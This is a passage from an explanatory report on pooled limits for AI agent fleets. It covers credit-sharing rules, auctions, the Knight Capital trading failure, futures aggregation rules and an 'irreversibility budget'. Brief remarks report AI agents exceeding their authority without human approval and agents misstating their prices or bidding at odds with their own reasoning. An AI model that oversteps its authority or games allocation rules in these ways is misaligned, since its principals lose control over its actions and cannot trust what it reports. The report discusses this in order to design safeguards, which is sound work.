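A rule that is efficient, credit-fair and anonymous has only one possible allocation at every step, so any such rule rewards this lie. A rule that treats agents differently by name might avoid the problem, but that is an open question, and few companies would join a pool on such terms.

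A designer has to give up one of the properties. Max-min fairness in each round gives up credit fairness, and LendRecoup gives up strategyproofness. Freeman and colleagues' flexible lending rule is strategyproof but wastes some of the pool. Each agent starts with one token for each unit it will contribute over a fixed number of rounds, and spends one for each unit it receives. In their example with three agents and four rounds, A spends its four tokens in the first two rounds. In the third round, A needs one more unit but has no tokens left, and B and C get 1.5 units each, although B needs only one and C none. The rule also guarantees each agent only half of what it would have had alone, though in simulations every agent got at least 98 percent of that amount.

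### Tests on recorded demand

Vuppalapati and colleagues tested Karma on a shared memory system using 15 minutes of recorded memory needs from 100 Snowflake customers. The system reallocated memory every second, and α was ½. Data that did not fit in a customer's share of memory went to storage that was 50 to 100 times slower.

With max-min fairness in each round, the best-off customer received four times as much memory as the worst-off, compared with 1.5 times under Karma. The fastest customer's speed was 4.3 times the slowest's under max-min fairness and 1.8 times under Karma. Both rules kept about 95 percent of the memory in use and achieved similar overall speed, so Karma reduced inequality with almost no loss in total output.

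The researchers also tested hoarding, where customers always claimed at least their fair share, even when they needed less. Honest reporting would have met 1.17 to 1.6 times as much of the hoarders' needs. This supports the proof that exaggeration doesn't benefit customers, but the test did not include customers who strategically understated their needs.

Zahedi and Freeman compared four rules in simulations based on Google's records of computing requests from May 2011. Each of the 50 simulations had 50 agents and 500 rounds, and each agent's endowment equalled its average need.

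| Rule | Agents worse off than alone | Worst-off agent, compared with alone | Worst-off ÷ best-off, per unit of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min in each round | 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Max-min on running totals | 35.8% | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Karma, α = ½ | 36.5% | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 1.00 | 0.26 |

More than a third of agents would have been better off outside the pool under Karma, but their losses were small. On average, even the agent with the largest loss got 96 percent of what it would have had alone. LendRecoup prevented these losses. Its totals were less equal than Karma's, but still much more equal than with max-min fairness in each round. A company that can leave the pool may care more about a guarantee against such losses, while Karma may be better for departments of one company, which have to stay.

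The simulations set endowments using each agent's average need over the whole period, which an operator would not know in advance. If a company's needs grow far beyond its contribution, credits will not help it for long, because it has little to lend.

### Urgency

All these rules treat every needed unit as equally valuable. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when units differ in value. Suppose two agents share 2 units in each of two rounds, and both want all of them. A's work is urgent in the first round, so a unit is worth 1 to A then but only 0.1 in the second. B's values are reversed. Their requests look identical, so a credit rule splits the units equally in each round, and each agent gets a total benefit of 1.1. If A had both units in the first round and B had both in the second, each would get 2.

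Agents can express urgency by asking for units only when it matters, but this can leave units idle. Suppose there are 2 units in each of two rounds. Only A can use the first round's units, which are worth 0.4 each to it, and both A and B value the second round's units at 1 each. If A takes the first round's units, B has priority for both units in the second round, and A's total benefit is 0.8. If A declines them, the agents split the second round's units, and A's total benefit is 1. A therefore does better by leaving 2 units idle that it could have used.

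Holding back still works reasonably well in many cases. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness* (Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos, 2023) studies a single item, such as a telescope, that goes in each round to the applicant that has had it least often relative to its fair share. Ideally, an agent would get the item in the rounds it values most, up to its fair share. If the item's value to the agent varies independently from round to round, the agent can secure at least half of that ideal benefit, whatever the others do. No rule can guarantee every agent more than about 63 percent of the ideal in all cases.

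An agent often does better by applying for more rounds than its fair share. If it is entitled to one round in fifty and all values within a range are equally likely, it can guarantee itself 80 percent of the ideal by applying in the most valuable fifth of rounds. The guarantee is weaker if its urgent rounds follow a pattern, because rivals can then predict them and apply at the same time.

The alternative is to let agents state how much a unit is worth to them. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes a separate scheme, also called karma, in which users bid credits. Google's Quota Marketplace sets changing credit prices for several hundred thousand chips.

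### Agents that vanish and agents with several names

Credits help only agents that return to use them. Sivan and colleagues describe n agents that share a pool of n units per round for n rounds. Suppose there are ten agents. One needs all ten units in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the other nine want all ten units in every round. A credit rule has no information about future demand, so it gives each agent one unit in the first round. The first agent ends with 1 unit and the others with 11 each. Giving the first agent all ten units in the first round would have left every agent with 10 units.

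Many AI agents exist for only one task, so the account should belong to the principal, whose later agents can then use the credits that earlier ones earned. If a principal leaves and withdraws its hardware while in debt, however, the agents that lent to it still have credits, but the units that would have repaid them are gone.

A user can gain credits by leaving and returning under a new name, because Karma gives newcomers the average balance of the existing users. After the third round of the five-round example, A has 6 credits, B has 7 and C has 11. If A left and rejoined under another name, it would have 9.

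Registering several names at once is a more direct way to cheat, and it works under both Karma and Duru. If two principals share a pool and one registers eight names while the other registers one, the first gets eight of the nine fair shares. *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* points out that such a gain is possible even when the software handles each request correctly.

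LendRecoup is less exposed because claims depend on what each agent contributes. Eight names with an eighth of a GPU each have the same combined endowment as one name with a whole GPU. But a principal can still use separate names to delay repayment. Suppose it contributes two GPUs and owes two units. Under one name, it has no claim in the next shortage. If it had registered the GPUs under separate names and borrowed through only one, it could still claim a full unit through the other. It would repay at most one unit per round through the indebted name, and could withdraw that name before repaying everything. An operator could prevent this by keeping one balance per principal and holding the hardware until the principal has repaid its debt.

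## Spawn: auctioning computer time to competing programs

Credit rules are based only on quantities, so they treat an urgent request the same as a non-urgent one of the same size. The operator could give urgent work more weight, but *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out that users who choose their own weights will always ask for the highest. An administrator who sets the weights instead has to keep up with every change in the users' work. In an auction, users who claim their work is urgent have to back the claim with a higher bid.

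In 1968, Ivan Sutherland described an auction for blocks of time on a PDP-1, a computer that served one person at a time. People ran the auction by hand. Others proposed ways to price computer time in the same years, but interest soon faded. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* says this was because the schemes were complicated for what they achieved, and because most shared computers had cooperative users and a single owner.

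### Why an honest bid can be best

Suppose three agents each want one of two equal slots, and they bid 9, 6 and 4. The two highest bidders win, and both pay 4, the highest losing bid. If each agent bid what a slot is worth to it, the winners gain 5 and 2. With only one slot for sale, the winner would pay the second-highest bid, so economists call this a second-price auction.

No agent can do better by bidding more or less than a slot is worth to it. The agent that values a slot at 6 pays 4 whether it bids 5, 6 or 60, and if it bids less than 4 it loses a slot it could have had at a profit. The agent that values a slot at 4 could win by bidding 7, but the highest losing bid would then be 6, so it would pay 2 more than the slot is worth to it. Honest bidding works in general because an agent's own bid decides only whether it wins, while the other bids set the price, and an honest bid wins exactly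 when that price is below the agent's value.

This stops being true when an agent wants several slots. If the first agent also values a second slot at 5 and bids for both, the bids are 9, 6, 5 and 4. It still wins one slot, but its own losing bid raises the price to 5. It would have paid less by hiding its interest in the second slot. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments solve this by charging each agent the value that the others lose because of its bids. Without the first agent's bids, the others would have won slots worth 6 + 4 = 10 to them. With its bids, they get 6, so the first agent pays 4.

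### How Spawn funded and sold time

Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992), in *Spawn*, built a working market of this kind at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The goods were short periods on office workstations whose owners were not using them, typically 60 seconds each. Every workstation ran its own auction:

1. Programs sent bids that stated a length of time, an amount of money and a brief description of the task.
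2. Just before the current period ended, the auction accepted the highest bid at the second-highest price. If there was only one bidder, the time was free.
3. The program already on the machine could stay if it paid the going price. This mattered because Spawn could not move or restart a program, so one that ran out of money lost its unfinished work.
4. If a program used more time than it had bought, Spawn shut it down.

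Money reached the programs through a tree of sponsors. A user's main program received a steady income and shared it with the child programs it started, which could fund children of their own. A parent could divide its income as it liked and keep some in reserve, but it could not create money, so starting more children did not raise a user's total income. Agent Contracts applies the same rule to token budgets. The tree grew when prices were low, because the same income paid for more machines, and shrank when prices rose.

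Human administrators decided how much income each user received, and users could earn more by selling time on their own workstations. Income limited how much a user could spend but not how much computer time that money bought, so a program with almost no money could occupy every machine on an idle network.

### What the funding bought

Waldspurger and colleagues tested Spawn with simulations that split easily into independent parts. On one to nine machines, the simulations ran about 90 percent as fast as they did without Spawn. Doubling the length of each period from 60 to 120 seconds reduced the overhead from 10.3 to 7.6 percent.

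They then had several users compete and compared each user's share of the income with its share of the machines. These are the results of two runs on simulated networks, converted to percentages:

| Network | Share of funding | Share of machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 36 machines, funding 10 : 5 : 1 | 62.5%, 31.3%, 6.3% | 68.1%, 26.3%, 5.6% |
| 64 machines, funding 3 : 2 : 1 | 50.0%, 33.3%, 16.7% | 51.6%, 30.9%, 17.5% |

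Prices also tracked total income. On six real machines with a total income of $0.06 a second, the average price settled at $0.0098 per machine, close to the expected $0.01. In another test, a new program doubled the total income, and the price doubled within a few auctions. Urgent work still had to wait for a machine. A new program with 70 percent of the income waited 155 seconds for its first machine, then held about 60 percent of the machine time.

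But each program in Spawn bid all the money it had, without calculating what a minute of computer time was worth to it. Suppose programs A, B and C receive $1, $2 and $3 before every auction on a single machine, and save whatever they do not spend.

| Auction | A bids | B bids | C bids | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | C | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | C (after a tie) | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | B | 3 |
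| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | C | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | B | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 | C | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | A | 6 |

A wins the seventh auction because it has saved for seven rounds, not because its work has become urgent. When Waldspurger and colleagues ran this example for much longer, C, B and A won auctions in the ratio 3.43 : 2 : 1. The price averaged $6, the sum of the three incomes, but kept fluctuating between $3 and $8.

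They concluded that an operator could get the same result with less trouble by skipping the auction and dividing the machine in proportion to income. Someone would still have to set the weights. In Spawn the administrators did this, so the market implemented their priorities but did not reveal how urgent anyone's work was.

When agents pay real money and choose their own bids, economists call proportional division the Kelly mechanism. Bids of 9, 6 and 4 for 100 units would buy about 47, 32 and 21 units, and each agent would pay its full bid. Agents then have a reason to bid less than their true value, because a higher bid raises the price of every unit they buy. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), in which language-model agents played this game, cites a proof that such behaviour can waste at most a quarter of the achievable value.

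### Expiring money, tight budgets and collusion

Honest bidding is best only if an agent values the credits it doesn't spend. When credits expire, the auction ranks agents by how many credits they have left. Suppose B has 12 credits that expire when its task ends, and the slot would save it a few seconds. B loses nothing by bidding all 12, so it beats A, which has 5 credits and an urgent job.

Even with real money, a budget can make honest bidding less profitable. Suppose an agent has $6 to spend on two auctions and values a slot at $9 in each. The highest rival bid is $6 in the first auction and $2 in the second. If the agent bids honestly, it wins the first slot for $6, gains $3 and has nothing left for the second. If it bids $5 in the first auction, it loses, but it wins the second slot for $2 and gains $7.

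*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in an auction for places in a model server's queue. Each bid is the stated value of moving a request from the back of the queue to the front, and a place halfway along is worth half the bid. If three requests have bids of 9, 6 and 4, they run in that order. Under VCG, the first bidder pays 5, because without that bid the other two would have received 6 + 2 = 8 in value instead of 3. The second pays 2 and the last pays nothing.

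The auction also has to keep requests together if they begin with the same text, so that the server can process that text once. It ranks such a group by its average bid. Suppose two requests that begin with the same text bid 9 and 1, and an unrelated request bids 6. The group's average is 5, so the unrelated request goes first, even though one request in the group bid 9. Harris and colleagues prove that keeping requests together always preserves at least half the achievable value. In tests with a queue of 1,024 requests, their auction delivered roughly 80 percent of the value of a strict ranking by bid, but the strict ranking made the average wait for a first token up to twelve times as long. Compared with an equally efficient order that ignored bids, the auction raised the total value by 12 to 18.6 percent when the values were independent. The researchers generated the values and made every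 bid honest, so the tests measure the scheduling but not how real bidders behave.

For users with a budget, Harris and colleagues wrote a bidding program. It multiplies the value of every request by 1/(1 + μ), where μ starts at zero. After each batch of requests, μ changes by

η × (amount paid − target spending)

but never falls below zero, and η sets the size of the step. If the target is $4, the user pays $6 and η is 0.1, μ rises to 0.2, and the program bids $7.50 for a request worth $9. As long as demand follows a stable pattern, the program's total shortfall against the best possible bids grows at most with the square root of the number of batches, so the average shortfall per batch shrinks towards zero.

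When many users run such programs, their discounts differ. A request worth $9 to a user who bids half its value loses to one worth $6 to a user who bids the full value. In simulations, this lowered the total value by about 10 percent.

Neither VCG payments nor second prices prevent collusion. In the auction with bids of 9, 6 and 4, the two winners could each pay the third agent 1.5 to bid nothing. The price would fall from 4 to 0, so each winner would save 2.5 after the payment, and the third agent would earn 3. Spawn let a program name others as "friendly", and the auction then ignored their bids when it set the price. This stopped a user's own programs from bidding against each other, but rivals could have used it to collude, and Spawn had no protection against deliberate cheating. Harris and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

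### Karma as a currency for bidding

An operator can use an artificial currency to run auctions without favouring rich users. Shneidman and colleagues list several ways such currencies fail. Heavy users run out of credits and can't get resources, other users hoard credits or leave with them so that too few circulate, and every newcomer given free credits causes inflation.

*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) proposes a currency, karma, that users pay to each other. Agents state prices, whereas in the separate Karma rule of Vuppalapati and colleagues they state quantities. Pairs of agents, repeatedly drawn at random from a large population, compete for one item, such as the right to cross a junction first. Each agent knows its own urgency but not the other's, and both bid karma. An agent that gives way gains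 karma for a later contest.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends the idea to many users and resources. After each round, a user's balance changes from k to

k − p + g

where p is what the user paid and g is what it receives back. Suppose A, B and C hold 10 karma each and bid 9, 6 and 4 for two slots. If both winners pay 4 and the system returns the 8 karma in equal parts, A and B end with about 8.7 and C with about 12.7. The total is still 30, and C can bid more next time.

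Agents can use karma only for later access, but this gives them a reason to save it, which they don't have with credits that expire. Here too, the principal has to hold the account if each agent lasts for only one task.

Elokda and colleagues prove that the model always has a stationary Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing how it bids while the others keep to their strategies, and the distribution of karma across the population stays the same. The proof does not imply that agents reveal their true urgency, because they also have to ration their karma. Numerically, the researchers found that if all agents are alike and care enough about the future, the item tends to go to the agent that needs it more, and access evens out over time. Populations with different kinds of agents produced some unwanted effects, which the researchers countered by redistributing karma.

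Returning every payment keeps the total amount of karma steady, but users can still hoard it or, as under the Karma rule, gain by rejoining under a new name. Elokda and colleagues found only one practical use of this kind of idea, among American food banks, which receive "shares" that they use to bid for donated food. Food banks are easy to identify and will need food again next month. Neither is true of most software agents, although *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes something similar for personal assistants, which would earn a virtual currency when they yield to another user's request.

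### Language models as bidders

All these results assume that bidders calculate well, and language models often don't. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) replaced people with models in classic experiments on double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices. The models' markets approached the price that balances supply and demand more slowly than human markets did, or never reached it, and allocated goods less efficiently.

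A model may also calculate the best option and then bid something else. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) reports cases of this in a study of small reasoning models in auctions. The same written reasoning could also lead to different bids, depending on whether the software marked the reasoning as finished before asking for the answer. An operator who sees a low bid therefore can't be sure that the task is unimportant.

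A simpler auction format may help. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compares sealed second-price auctions with rising-clock auctions, where the price goes up in steps and each model decides only whether to stay in. The last model left pays the price at which its final rival dropped out, so both formats give the same result if everyone acts sensibly. With the clock, a model only has to leave when the price passes its own value, without predicting what others might bid.

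Most of these experiments concern ordinary goods. The system in *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) comes closer to an auction of tokens, because cooperating agents bid for the right to send each other messages under a hard budget for each round. A trained network separate from the language model estimates how much each message would help the team, and only messages that score above the round's average enter the auction. This makes the agents selective, but a weak message can enter when all the others are worse, and a useful one may stay out when the others are excellent.

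In other systems, agents bid for work. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), four sizes of the Qwen3 model compete for tasks. The largest costs $0.36 per million tokens and the smallest $0.05, so giving the smallest a task it can handle with the same number of tokens saves 86 percent. In another such design, agents bid for successive steps of a job. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) warns that the proof behind this design requires each agent to compete with an exact copy of itself. Real agents differ in cost and skill, and one with no close rival can profit by misstating its price. The paper tests four algorithms that learn to do this.

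Bidding also uses tokens from the shared pool. If an agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning to bid for a call that uses 5,000, the auction adds 10 percent to the call's token use. Bidding takes fewer tokens if the principal states once what a task is worth and a small program, like the one Harris and colleagues wrote, places the bids.

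## The US market access rule and Knight Capital: aggregate limits on automated trading

On US stock exchanges, programs already place orders faster than a person can check them, and brokers are legally required to cap the total. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this requirement, Rule 15c3-5 or the "market access rule", in November 2010. Less than two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in a burst of trades that its software could not stop. Futures markets have a separate rule on whose positions count together, which prevents traders from multiplying a limit by splitting their accounts.

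### What a broker must check

Only members and subscribers can send orders directly to an exchange, so most investors go through a broker. Some customers' programs send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, covers these customers too.

Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker's controls must reject an order before it reaches the market if:

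- it would take the customer's total past a credit limit, or the whole firm's total past a capital limit, that the broker set in advance;
- its price or size is out of range, or it seems to duplicate another order; or
- the customer may not trade that security, or the order breaks another legal requirement that applies before entry.

The first check is a collective cap. The rule does not prescribe an amount or formula, and brokers can add narrower limits for a sector or a single security. A sound total includes open orders, which work like reservations in a token budget. Suppose a customer with a $10 million limit has bought $6 million of shares and has open orders for another $3 million. A new $2 million order would bring the total to $11 million, so the broker rejects it.

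The rule limits what each broker lets through, so a customer who uses three brokers has three separate limits.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial checks, so a customer's own risk software is not enough. A broker may let a customer that is itself a registered broker carry out some of the legal checks, if that customer knows the final investor better. It can't hand over the financial checks, and it remains responsible for all of the checks. At least once a year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

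### How Knight lost $460 million

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and sent "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. In an old feature called Power Peg, a counter added up the shares that the child orders had traded and stopped the router once they had filled the parent order. This was a shared limit on the child orders, much like a budget that a root task shares with its sub-agents.

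The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the limit disappeared:

1. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program and did not retest Power Peg, which no longer stopped when a parent order was complete.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
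4. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that the exchanges had already filled.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to millions of child orders and more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades per second and 19,000 per parent order.

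The staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the error while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made things worse, because more orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

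### A limit that could not stop anything

Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. The positions totaled $6.65 billion, but a cap on the difference between them would have counted only $350 million.

Trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order went into an internal account called the 33 Account. The account had a $2 million limit on its gross position, which counts purchases and short sales together. But Knight had not connected this limit to any software that could stop orders, and the unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit.

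If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. Even a limit of $500 million would have taken effect in under four minutes. Knight lost about 7 percent of its final positions. At that percentage, stopping at $500 million would have limited the loss to about $35 million.

Knight's other safeguards failed in different ways:

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the orders |
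|---|---|
| Position limits for some trading groups | They left out open orders |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened for use in the opening auction, including the 212 |
| PMON, a screen that showed positions after each trade | It did not display the limits, send alerts or block orders, and it fell behind when volume was high |
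| 97 automatic emails before the market opened, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them |

Knight had the necessary technology. Its software automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit and loss limits, but Knight had not applied the idea to the firm as a whole.

Stopping all of the firm's trading would have blocked legitimate customer orders along with the faulty ones. Knight could not easily have stopped only the faulty orders, because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources and staff could not quickly identify where the new positions came from. Recording which program caused each trade would have made a narrower stop possible.

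The market access rule had applied to Knight for a year by then. A review led by Knight's compliance department had found the firm's controls sufficient, but it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading, and Knight fixed only the system involved. The chief executive's March 2012 certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not state that its controls complied.

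In the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine, among other things, whether its firm-wide limits were automatically connected to order entry. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what the error had cost, so Knight already had a much stronger financial reason to prevent the error.

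The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, 2026), but some brokers fall short of it. *Market Access Rule*, a list of failings and good practices from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that rely on several separate control systems without considering them together. For example, a firm might fail to add up the messages that one customer sends through different connections. Other firms let an exchange set their financial limits.

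FINRA also describes how brokers can make limits more flexible while keeping them effective. Some use soft blocks, which hold an order until an employee reviews it and records a reason for releasing it. A supervisor then checks whether the reasons were good. If a broker raises a customer's limit during the day, someone should approve the increase, and the limit should return to its old value afterwards.

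### When several accounts count as one

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts a speculator may hold in certain futures, agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) mentions 25 core contracts with federal limits for the month in which they fall due. For nine of them, all agricultural, federal limits apply in other months too. Genuine hedges, such as a farmer's sale of a future harvest, can be exempt.

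Traders could avoid these limits by opening more accounts if each account had its own limit, so Regulation 150.4 specifies which positions a trader must add together. *CFTC Adopts Amended Position Limit Aggregation Rules* (Monson and Liabo, 2017) describes the main tests. Traders must count positions in accounts whose trading they control, positions of companies or funds in which they own at least 10 percent, and positions of anyone with whom they trade by agreement, even an unspoken one.

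Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts and a trader owns three companies that hold 600 each. Each company is below the limit, but the trader is over it with 1,800 contracts, and opening a fourth company would not change that.

The ownership test can also overcount. Mondaq's *Navigating The Regulatory Trap Of Futures Position Limits* explains that an owner generally has to include all of a company's positions, not just a proportional share. An investor with 10 percent of two companies that hold 600 contracts each therefore counts 1,200 contracts instead of 120. If ten investors each own 10 percent of one of these companies, each of them counts all 600 of its contracts.

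The CFTC's 2016 amendments eased this problem with an exemption for owners who trade separately from their companies. According to the law firm Cadwalader (2016), the aim was to make control of trading the main reason for adding positions together. To qualify, the owner and the company must not know each other's trading decisions. They need separately developed trading systems, separate staff making trading decisions, and written procedures that keep each one's trade information from the other. Their risk management systems must not let them share trades or strategies.

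Other exemptions cover many passive investors in funds, some accounts that futures brokers manage, and positions from underwriting securities. Clients of an independent manager can also qualify. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the manager to make all the trading decisions without the client's daily direction.

Someone who runs the same strategy twice must add the positions together, even if they are managed separately. Sidley, another law firm, gives the joking example of two traders who want to launch a potato fund and an identical fund in the Cayman Islands.

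The CFTC has not fully enforced the amended rule. In 2017, its staff issued a "no-action" letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement under stated conditions, and has since extended the relief several times. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* reports that the latest extension, Letter 25-21, covers some duties to file notices and some to add positions together, including those for owned companies and for substantially identical strategies. According to the CFTC, as of May 2026 traders were not submitting the reports that Regulation 150.4 requires.

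### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's router was software that followed fixed instructions, but the market access rule applies to a broker's orders whether they come from a person, a conventional program or an AI agent. FINRA now warns brokers that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or work through so many steps that their actions are hard to audit. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC how it views trading by AI agents on retail platforms, as Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports.

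The most useful feature to copy is the check's position at a gateway that every paid action must pass. There it can refuse an action before it happens, and it still works if the software behind it fails. Knight had many controls at earlier points, but the fault occurred after them. The gateway should include pending actions in its total, and neither the agents nor their users should be able to change its limits. An operator can test whether the gateway enforces a limit by setting it very low and confirming that the next action fails. This test would have exposed the problem with the 33 Account.

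Adding up positions by who controls them also carries over, because it removes the gain from starting more sub-agents or opening more root tasks. The rule's treatment of agreements would cover principals who coordinate their agents. The test for identical strategies is less helpful because it applies when one person holds or controls several accounts. It would not cover a thousand unrelated customers whose agents run the same model and all make the same choice at once.

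Other features depend on institutions that most AI agents lack. Exchanges accept orders only from members and subscribers, so a trading program can't bypass its broker's check. By contrast, an agent with a credit card can buy from any online shop that accepts the card. A company can impose a similar check by keeping all passwords and payment details in its gateway, but this covers only its own agents.

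Brokers also know who their customers are, because the rule requires them to restrict access to people and accounts they have approved in advance. The CFTC's rule similarly depends on establishing who owns or controls an account. A website that allows anonymous accounts can't add up usage by principal, even if it counts each account's usage accurately.

A broker can add up orders for different stocks because market prices let it value each order almost immediately. Knight could find a price at which to exit even the positions it had taken by mistake. Many things that AI agents do, such as deleting customer records or sending a confidential file to the wrong person, have no market price and can't be reversed by a trade, so a limit on such losses needs another way to assign a number to each action.

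## The irreversibility budget: a fleet-wide limit on losses that cannot be undone

Sending money to the wrong supplier, deleting a database or signing a bad contract can each cause a loss that nobody can reverse. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose estimating that loss for every action before an agent takes it, and capping the total across all of an owner's agents at the amount the owner is prepared to lose. Their evidence comes only from a simulation.

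Their example is a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. The agents normally buy at different times, but one day all fifty receive the same alert about rising prices, and each sensibly decides to buy now. Every order is within its agent's limit, but one order from each agent could add up to $2.5 million.

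### What an action is charged

The charge for an action is based on its residual loss, which is what the owner would still lose after cancelling the action, claiming refunds and trying every other remedy. Nobody knows this amount in advance, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler use a measure that banks call value-at-risk, setting the charge high enough that the loss should stay below it 95 percent of the time.

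In the simulation, the company recovers 75 percent of an order's value on average, so it loses an average of $3,750 on a typical $15,000 order. But for one order in twenty, it loses more than 52 percent. The charge is based on this 52 percent figure, so for a $15,000 order it is 0.52 × $15,000 = $7,800.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) used the name "irreversibility budget" slightly earlier, for military agents. In that scheme, each use of a tool has a score between 0 and 1, and an agent whose scores add up to its limit must pause until a person authorises it to continue. A group can also have a joint limit. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones may use up to 5 points each, but only 25 together. The scores are not sums of money, and Sahoo does not derive them from measured losses.

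*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) prices each action by comparing it with a safer alternative. Instead of making a large payment, for example, the software can draft it for a person to approve, and instead of deleting a table it can record the proposed deletion. Each action uses up part of a reserve, except for payments below a fixed amount. Fifty agents could therefore all make small payments at once without reducing the reserve. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler deduct every purchase from one balance shared by the whole fleet.

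Value-at-risk has a serious flaw for rare disasters. Suppose a deletion has a 4 percent chance of destroying data worth $1 million and otherwise does no harm. The loss is zero at least 95 percent of the time, so the charge is zero. Agents could make 25 such deletions without using any of the budget, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 64 percent if the deletions were independent. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases, behaves better when losses are added up. With expected shortfall, the charge for one deletion would be $800,000.

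### How the software admits an action

Trusted control software stands between the agents and the outside world. It keeps a ledger for each agent, for each workflow (a group of agents on a joint job) and for the owner. An action has to fit within all three:

1. An agent proposes an action. The software works out what type of action it is from the tool and the request, without relying on the agent's description. If it can't tell, it assumes the most expensive type that could match.
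2. A separate pricing service calculates the charge, c.
3. The software checks each ledger. If the reserved amount, the amount already spent and c add up to more than the budget B in any of them, it refuses the action.
4. If the action fits everywhere, the software reserves c in all three ledgers.

The software runs the checks and makes the reservation in one indivisible step, as in a token budget with a lock, and settles the reservation afterwards. As with other nested limits, the reservation must fit within the ledger that has the least room left.

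Splitting an order into smaller ones doesn't help, because the charge depends on the total value and not on the number of orders. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves this for a more general rule. If the total so far is E and the next action adds x, the charge is

Φ(E + x) − Φ(E)

where Φ is any function that never falls as the total rises. When the charges for several actions are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the difference between the end and the start. The total charge is therefore the same for one large action as for many small ones. The proof covers a single account, so the owner still has to combine accounts under common control, as the rules for futures traders do.

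Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's software typically took 2.6 millionths of a second to check and update the ledgers on a single machine, without saving them to disk. Spreading the ledgers over several machines would make checks and updates slower or require escrow.

### Fifty agents and one price alert

The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. In a normal step, each of the 50 agents has a 0.05 percent chance of proposing an order, which gives about 50 × 0.0005 × 1,000 = 25 routine orders a day. After the price alert, the chance rises to 5 percent for 50 steps, which adds about 50 × 0.05 × 50 = 125 orders.

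If the company accepts all 150 orders at $15,000 each and loses a quarter of their value, it loses about $560,000, or 2.25 times its tolerance. The average loss in the simulation was slightly higher, at 2.4 times the tolerance, because a few large orders pulled the mean order size above the typical $15,000. With only the agents' individual limits in force, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs.

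With a shared budget of $250,000 and a charge of $7,800 per order, the software admits 32 typical orders. Together they lose an average of 32 × $3,750 = $120,000, or 0.48 times the tolerance. The simulation gave the same result, and losses never exceeded the tolerance in 300 runs.

The company could have divided the budget equally instead, but each agent would then get $5,000, too little to place even one typical order.

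Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then changed the number of agents while keeping the tolerance at $250,000. The losses in the table come from their simulation, and the other figures are calculated from typical orders.

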